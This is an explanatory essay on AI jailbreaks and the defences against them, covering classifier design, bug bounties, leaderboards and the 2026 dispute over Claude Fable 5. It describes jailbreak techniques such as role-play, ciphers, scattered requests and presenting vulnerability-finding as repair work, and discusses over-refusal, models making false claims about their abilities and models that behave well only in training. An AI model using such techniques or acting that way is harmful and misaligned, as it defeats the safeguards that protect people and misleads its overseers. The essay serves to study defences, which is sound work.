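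In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic chose a much narrower target: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and little else. They reasoned that a person without scientific training would need a chatbot's help with most of the many steps in making such a weapon. The answers would have to be detailed, and they would have to be reliable because this person couldn't spot mistakes.

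The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain, because a trick that gets one answer and then fails is much less useful to an attacker. The classifiers were not meant to block most of what people got from DAN in 2023, such as slurs, conspiracy theories and advice on picking locks.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The method starts with a list of rules, called a constitution, as in Anthropic's earlier work on training chatbots with AI feedback. The rules describe both forbidden and permitted subjects. In the chemical weapons example, the forbidden subjects include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted subjects help limit over-refusal by showing the classifier where the boundary is.

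A language model with no harmlessness training then writes requests and answers on all these subjects, and another model removes accidental refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors and have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for people to post jailbreaks online.

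The last step is to fine-tune two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's messages. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier reads the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Its training minimises

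loss = λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + Σ E(y, p)

where the sum runs over every position in the text, p is the estimate at that position, and y is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The error E is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. An estimate of 0.9 on a harmful text adds about 0.1 to the loss, and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the classifier learns to raise its estimate as early as it can. The first term, with weight λ, keeps the classifier practised at ordinary prediction.

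Checking every token lets the user see the answer as the model writes it, but the system can't take back what it has already shown. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each estimate with the highest estimate so far, because in real use a single high estimate stops the answer.

### More than 3,000 hours of attempts

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to use one method to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions about such weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader judged that it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer.

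None of the 113 reports met that standard for all ten questions. When the grader required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. The effort is usually described as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of the estimate. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, based partly on participants' self-reported time.

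One early report seemed to show a successful jailbreak, but the cause was an error in Anthropic's setup that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A classifier's effectiveness evidently also depends on how quickly the surrounding software acts on its decisions.

In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grader by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right details. Sharma and colleagues think the scores greatly overstate how useful many of these answers would have been.

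Partial success may not be enough for a weapon. The researchers assumed, from the best participant's results, that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. This is only an illustration, as they acknowledge. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an attacker could look up some of the missing details elsewhere.

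The team also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no harmlessness training and about 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Harmlessness training did very little against these prompts, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because many of them no longer asked for anything obviously harmful. That is also why even the unprotected model gave so few harmful answers.

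The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, and nearly all of those requests were presumably harmless. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the test showed that classifiers could resist determined attackers, but not that they could do so without refusing too many harmless requests.

### The fall from 86% to 4.4%

Anthropic then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. The team expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the success rate of about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts in automated tests fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The 86% figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on an unprotected model.

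In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the team applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons that the prototype had covered, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

These results come from two different systems. The thousands of hours of failed attempts were against the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 4.4% figure and the small increase in refusals come from a later system with a narrower task, which the researchers had tested only with automated attacks.

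The public then tested a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. From 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took them about 3,700 hours. They had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody managed it in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic counted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and another as a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

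The successful strategies included role-play, ciphers, and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, all familiar from the winter after ChatGPT's release. But attackers had two advantages in the demonstration that they would not have in practice. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a would-be poisoner could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while a company running a real service can investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers on what it finds.

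### Classifiers become a condition of release

Classifiers became part of Anthropic's rules for releasing a model in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third level of protection in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires stronger protections once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, or once Anthropic can't rule out that it has. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and described the decision as a precaution.

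The ASL-3 rules for users cover the same four kinds of weapon. Anthropic said the rules were not meant to stop jailbreaks on other subjects, jailbreaks that weren't universal, or requests for single, commonly available facts. Besides blocking text as it appeared, the company planned to look for jailbreaks that had got through and train new classifiers on imitations of them. Anthropic's later description of the plan adds more powerful classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and exemptions that let some users access models without the blocking.

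OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2025 it first applied the framework's High level for biology to a product, ChatGPT agent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's biology filter as working in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second check, which used more compute, examined only those.

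In its review of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic concluded that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but all three companies now have written policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do.

### A cheaper successor

Further red teaming exposed two weaknesses in Anthropic's first design. An attacker could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long harmless text, which the input classifier might not detect. An attacker could also get the chatbot to answer in veiled terms that made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier was not given.

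Such disguises make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, and found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A chatbot that gets more of its chemistry wrong is less useful to someone making a weapon, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

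Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run. The team then added a lighter classifier to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. Because the lighter classifier didn't block anything itself, many false alarms were acceptable.

The final design replaces that first classifier with a probe, a simple formula that combines the activations the chatbot has already computed while writing. For a model of 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls on a separate classifier and combines the two:

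final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The probe and the classifier together did better than either alone. Their mistakes were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers, and a second layer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

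| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Requests refused per million | Cost relative to first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 730 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 380 | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 360 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 500 | 3.5% |

The clearest result is that the new design uses less compute. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cunningham and colleagues contrast with 0.38% the year before. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement.

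The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because so few jailbreaks succeeded. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

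Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had found none for the previous design either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

OpenAI also added new classifiers that read the activations of its two larger GPT-5.6 models and can stop an answer partway, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company treated the models as High capability in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. Its cyber safeguards for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Without these outer safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, so most of the extra protection came from the safeguards rather than the model itself.

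GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training methods, so refusal training was still useful after developers added classifiers. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most dangerous abilities rather than relying only on training and classifiers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

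### How long an expert needs

Companies design their own tests and decide which results to publish, so outside tests are especially useful. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers obtained through these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

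In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak for one leading model. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new one. The institute attributes the longer time to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment. It expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert.

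Each of those times is for one system, and progress looks quite different elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, contrasted about five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to protect. A developer can block questions about growing a dangerous pathogen without annoying many people, but a question about breaking into a computer may well come from someone whose job is to defend it.

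More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. It attributed the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

The institute continued to bypass safeguards in 2026. In February it announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Decoder, it later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

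The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch. Penligent, a security company, points out that the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack, and that they developed some of the attacks within hours. The results therefore don't measure how easily a member of the public could do the same. They do show that some universal jailbreaks remained after OpenAI had added layers of protection and used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for them.

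### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, compared companies in July 2026 by running the same attacks on each one's model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, many of them from forums, published papers and public code. Some carried the harmful request, and others added something to it, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The researchers adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

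The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and experts designed another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-designed | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
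|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Grok and Gemini did very badly in these tests. More than three quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks at $24. The newer Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological jailbreaks that experts had found for Grok 4.3, but did no better in the other four areas.

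The zeros don't rule out working jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. With 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 working jailbreaks. The $14,000 is a similar statistical limit, an estimate of the least that an attacker using FAR.AI's method would probably have to spend, given that the method had found nothing so far.

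FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often the most effective. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. The technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks that continued over several messages. The attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with longer attacks for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from the low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For Claude models, it rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts.

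A failed basic search therefore shows that an attacker has to do more than recombine public techniques, but not how much more. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol and the UK institute found several, but these results can be consistent because the institute's experts had more access to the system and could change their approach after each failure.

FAR.AI turned the same idea into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets dangerous help from it. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block with publicly described methods, though a model that passes may still be insecure. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers check inputs, outputs and the model's written reasoning, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

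Testers still define a successful jailbreak differently. The Anthropic bounty required answers to every question, FAR.AI required 75% in one area, and the UK institute looked for accuracy close to that of an unprotected model. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale rates each jailbreak from zero to three on four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first counts most, and a jailbreak that works every time but gives an attacker nothing new would rate as minor under this draft.

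### The cost to harmless users

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a chemist and that a classifier blocks half of these requests and no others. The chatbot would be much less useful to chemists, but the overall refusal rate would be only 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

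The effect can be large, as it was for Claude Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI ran it with an option that passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the combination scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals counted the blocked requests as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its average over the company's whole index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of the tests didn't cover the guarded subjects.

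These are exam questions, and few of them could help anyone build a weapon, so the safeguards that withstood FAR.AI's attacks were also blocking a great deal of harmless science. Passing requests to an older model helps, and OpenAI offers a similar option for GPT-5.6, but the people affected get a weaker model for the work where they might most want the stronger one. OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse.

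### Models without outside checks

A classifier protects only the systems that run it. FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker blocked by Claude's safeguards could switch to Grok or Gemini for very little money. Anthropic has published its general method, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference. But building and running such safeguards takes work, and each company decides how much to do.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect. When a company runs the model, every request passes through its classifiers, but users who run it on their own computers can leave the classifiers out. They can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't patch the copies people already have. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

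A stolen copy of a closed model would have the same problem. This is one reason ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls to protect Claude's parameters, such as limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store them.

For open models, the protection would have to be in the parameters. The UK institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely this works. Until such a method works, classifiers on closed models mainly delay misuse while open models catch up. The institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones at the end of 2025.

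## What became of the claim that harmlessness training worked?

By 2026 the best-protected chatbots depended heavily on classifiers, monitoring and limits on who could use them. Whether this means harmlessness training had failed depends on what it was supposed to do. After collecting the first ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2022, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that they showed OpenAI's approach was futile, because people will find a way to use any ability a system has. One reader asked which goal he thought the approach could not achieve.

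The claim that harmlessness training worked could mean that a model behaves well with ordinary users, or that it resists people determined to break it. It could also mean that the model's values have changed, so that it refuses to help a poisoner for something like the reasons a decent person would. A model can satisfy one version of the claim and fail another. For example, a chatbot that refuses every plain request for a poison but answers every disguised one would cause few problems for ordinary users, but it would not stop a determined poisoner.

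### What developers had claimed

Developers mostly claimed that their models behaved well in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers had warned of failures in 2022, as had OpenAI in its launch post for ChatGPT. When OpenAI reported the 82% fall in answers to disallowed requests with GPT-4, it acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. By June 2026 the admissions were broader. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider".

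The jailbreaks didn't refute anything the companies had formally promised. Some people in the field, including Jan Leike and the inventors of circuit breakers, hoped for more than that. ChatGPT's answers also made its safeguards seem stronger to users than the launch post did, since it often claimed to be unable to do things that it then did for someone who asked differently.

The case for the modest claim is strong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that harmlessness training protects people against accidental harm, not intentional misuse, and that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model. Training has made it much rarer for someone who asks for help with homework to get a racist rant. By this standard, DAN is hardly evidence of failure, because its users pasted in a page of instructions to get such output deliberately.

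But even the modest claim is only approximately true. When people share a product, like the children's story website that began producing pictures of beheadings, one person's deliberate jailbreak can expose others to harmful output by accident. Lu and colleagues also found that models can drift from their assistant character without any jailbreak.

Nobody has shown that training alone can make a model resist determined attackers. Zou and colleagues doubted that it would, given the history of image classifiers. The best evidence that it can is probably how well Claude 2 resisted their suffixes and how well GPT-6 Astra resisted OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks. But both models faced attacks prepared in advance, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against such attacks.

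Testing whether training changes a model's values is harder, because a jailbreak can work by deception. A pharmacist who accepts a forged prescription has made a mistake but may have good values. One participant in the 2022 discussion compared ChatGPT to a clever nine-year-old guarding a door, told to chat politely with everyone who wants to get in. Such a child might sincerely want to keep people out and still be tricked into letting someone in.

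Deception doesn't explain every case. Scott Alexander noted that ChatGPT, when asked to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, would explain in his voice why its actions were wrong and then do them anyway. Later findings by Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The most encouraging evidence that training can change more than surface behaviour comes from Anthropic's experiment with ethical advice, but the company's interpretability team still thought in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

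### The argument of December 2022

Yudkowsky thought that OpenAI had probably believed it was trying hard, but had nobody on its team who was really creative at breaking things, so people on the internet beat it in a day. He expected this to keep happening if training only adds narrow patches. He argued that people who search for many routes to the same ability can get around a patch more easily than developers can add one, even though the developers have more time and better access to the system.

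Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, thought this showed a poor understanding of the company. The attacks were easy to find, and OpenAI had written that the model would sometimes comply with harmful instructions. He found it hard to believe that the staff had included this warning only as a hedge, or had thought the model failed at random one time in a hundred.

Christiano also thought it was reasonable to release the model with weak protections. The information was already easy to find with a search engine, and a user who has to coax it out as a poem gains little convenience. OpenAI's main worries were probably bad publicity and nudging users in bad directions, and refusals that took work to get around dealt with most of that. A public failure would also attract researchers to the problem and give competitors something to improve on. His objections to the release were that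 it created hype and sped up AI development. He suspected that OpenAI overstated how much it learned from users, which helped it justify shipping sooner.

Yudkowsky replied that people easily convince themselves after an event that they had expected it. He suggested that OpenAI could publish hashes of its four best attacks before its next launch. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can practically recover the text from the code. Once OpenAI released the text of an attack, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the company had known about the attack before the launch.

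He based his suspicion partly on ChatGPT's false statements about its own abilities, which he thought its trainers had believed. Another participant thought the model was more likely generalising from a few example answers. The model had also told a user that it could not give false answers, which surely nobody at OpenAI believed.

Leike later said that OpenAI had been aware of the problem before the release, which supports Christiano's view of what the company knew. But Yudkowsky had said he would discount this kind of after-the-fact statement. Even if OpenAI knew that the model could fail, it may not have known how many ways strangers would find to make it fail within a day.

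Christiano's argument about harm fits what is known about the jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023, which mostly produced offensive text and information available elsewhere. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable, because they might find new flaws in a company's software, which a search engine can't do.

Alexander was less concerned with what OpenAI had expected. The company had tried very hard to prevent certain outputs and had failed. He thought it was bad in general that leading AI companies couldn't control their AIs, even if one didn't care whether a chatbot explained how to hotwire a car. He would have worried less if the companies had a better technique ready for much smarter systems, but the people he had talked to freely admitted that they didn't.

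He doubted that more of the same training would be enough. He read Redwood Research's project as showing that about 6,000 training examples had halved the rate at which people found failures. If every further 6,000 halved it again, a thousandfold reduction would take about ten halvings, or 60,000 examples, and some failures would remain. This estimate is rather optimistic, since Redwood's training didn't reduce failures on ordinary stories.

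Alexander also worried about what would happen when the training did work. Punishing a model for offensive answers can make it more likely to give false ones, and punishing false answers can make it less helpful. An AI that understood its situation could also behave well during training and badly afterwards. The 2022 jailbreaks were not evidence of this last problem, because ChatGPT misbehaved openly for anyone who asked in the right way.

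### Two forecasts

Alexander expected OpenAI to collect the thousands of jailbreaks users had found and train its chatbots to resist them. He thought that in a few months or years the chatbots might approach the security of ordinary computer systems, which a spy agency and a few obsessives can break but everyone else uses as intended.

Alexander's prediction had roughly come true by 2026, but only for some companies and subjects. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost over a hundred times more to find on the strongest of four leading models than on the weakest, and experts with enough time and access could still break one of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. The protection came largely from separate classifiers rather than the extra RLHF Alexander had in mind.

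In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety company co-founded by Zico Kolter, launched a public tracker of model risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure from attackers.

Ordinary computer security also has established ways to report flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic had opened a reporting programme about a month earlier, but only for cyber jailbreaks of one model.

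Alexander thought this level of security would stop being enough once a single failure could be disastrous. That is roughly true of biological weapons, which is why developers concentrated their classifiers on that area.

The other forecast came from a comment on Mowshowitz's post, apparently by Jacob Hilton, another co-author of the InstructGPT paper. He expected that making models resist jailbreaks well enough for practical purposes would be easier than stopping them from making things up.

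His reasons had to do with training. Pretraining gives a model a strong tendency to make things up, and supervised fine-tuning can reinforce it if the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. Reinforcement learning can help by penalising a false answer more than an admission of ignorance. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a false one costs k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right should then answer only if

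p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With k = 19, it should answer only when it is more than 95% sure, and even then it will sometimes be wrong.

One of the inventors of RLHF added that the original method couldn't teach this well because it learns from rankings. A person who ranks a true answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a falsehood, gives the same ranking whether the falsehood is slightly worse or 19 times worse.

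For jailbreaks, Hilton thought the main difficulty would be generating attacks strong enough to train on. That was a good guess, since much of the later work on adversarial training and classifiers went into generating attacks automatically.

It is harder to say whether his forecast came true. Models still make things up, people still jailbreak them, and no common scale compares the two. The problem was nearly solved in 2022 if "practical purposes" means that people who aren't trying to break a chatbot rarely get a jailbroken answer, but it remains unsolved if the phrase means that experts always fail. A sensible standard in between is that someone using public techniques can't get dangerous help, and by that standard the best developers have made a lot of progress on a few subjects. Jailbreaks on those subjects are easier to block than made-up facts, because a classifier can catch nearly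 everything that looks like advice on growing a pathogen, while a false statement can be about anything and usually looks like a true one.

Hilton hoped nobody would conclude from success against jailbreaks that much smarter models would be as easy to align. Another participant expected developers to solve the problem eventually, but hoped simple fixes would fail, so that people would have to invent methods that might also work on an AI that deliberately deceives them. Simple fixes did fail, but the classifiers developers turned to mainly detect dangerous text and provide little evidence of whether the model itself is trustworthy.

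### Making jailbreaks narrow or expensive

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that each one unlocked very little, or very expensive to produce. It didn't claim that the model was impossible to jailbreak. It planned to detect and stop successful attacks through monitoring, and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate them. Anthropic had also asked outsiders and its own staff to attack the safeguards, and in thousands of hours none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

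Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations and relied on Fable's safeguards to keep those abilities from everyone else.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every 10,000 requests are harmful. A classifier with a small margin might miss two of them and block 20 harmless requests, while one with a large margin might miss none and block 300. Anthropic made the margin for Fable much larger than in any earlier release, and users complained about it.

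Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something within the safety margin, or sometimes something ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak enables one particular dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

Under these definitions, a company can admit that people regularly jailbreak its model and still maintain that its safeguards work. This is reasonable, and banks take a similar position on fraud. But it depends on correctly judging how serious each jailbreak is, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one was.

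### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI models.

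According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. He relied on a power in a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies, which one expert said the department had never used. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

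Anthropic understood from its conversations with officials that the cause was a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the researchers' paper, described it in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. After Fable refused to review it for security problems, they presented the work as a repair job. They then turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand over several steps.

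Users had tried similar disguises on ChatGPT in 2022. One claimed to own a chemical factory and asked which chemicals to protect from thieves who wanted to make drugs. A chatbot that refused all such questions would be of little use to police or real factory owners. Fable's case is harder because repairing code really is defensive work. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making its models worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes.

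The government never published the standard it wanted Fable to meet. Reuters reported that the government was seeking assurances that the models could not be used to harm the United States. Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that this complaint showed a poor understanding of AI, since everyone who works closely with these models knows that people can break them. If the government was insisting on models that nobody could hack, no company could comply.

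The officials had a better case than this suggests. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release widely, and a way around them had surfaced within days. No one could tell from one demonstration how much further the method might go. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", as The Decoder recalled.

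The published evidence still mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of an attack. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing unique to Fable. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it also gave Moussouris the paper and asked for her assessment. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The Commerce Department declined to comment on its reasons.

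The two sides also disagreed about the launch. On 2 June President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government checks of advanced models before release. Officials accused Anthropic of launching Fable before the office that would run the checks existed. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release.

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter had 126 signatures, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that Fable and Mythos were not uniquely good at finding flaws, that reviewing code for security is not an offensive ability, and that the order took tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. The signatories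 didn't all agree on whether the government should regulate AI, but they wanted any rules to be based on scientific evidence and a transparent process. The argument that perfect safeguards are impossible came mainly from Anthropic and The Decoder, and the letter's case didn't depend on it.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing. The company reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

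The dispute in effect ended when Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise one known method, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' jailbreaks. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and The Decoder noted that users had already found the model too restrictive. Anthropic repeated that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the government got no guarantee that this one would be.

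### Rating jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from zero to four, each meant to be several times more severe than the one below. The level depends on much the same four questions that the Frontier Model Forum's later scale uses. If a jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, the scoring stops at zero.

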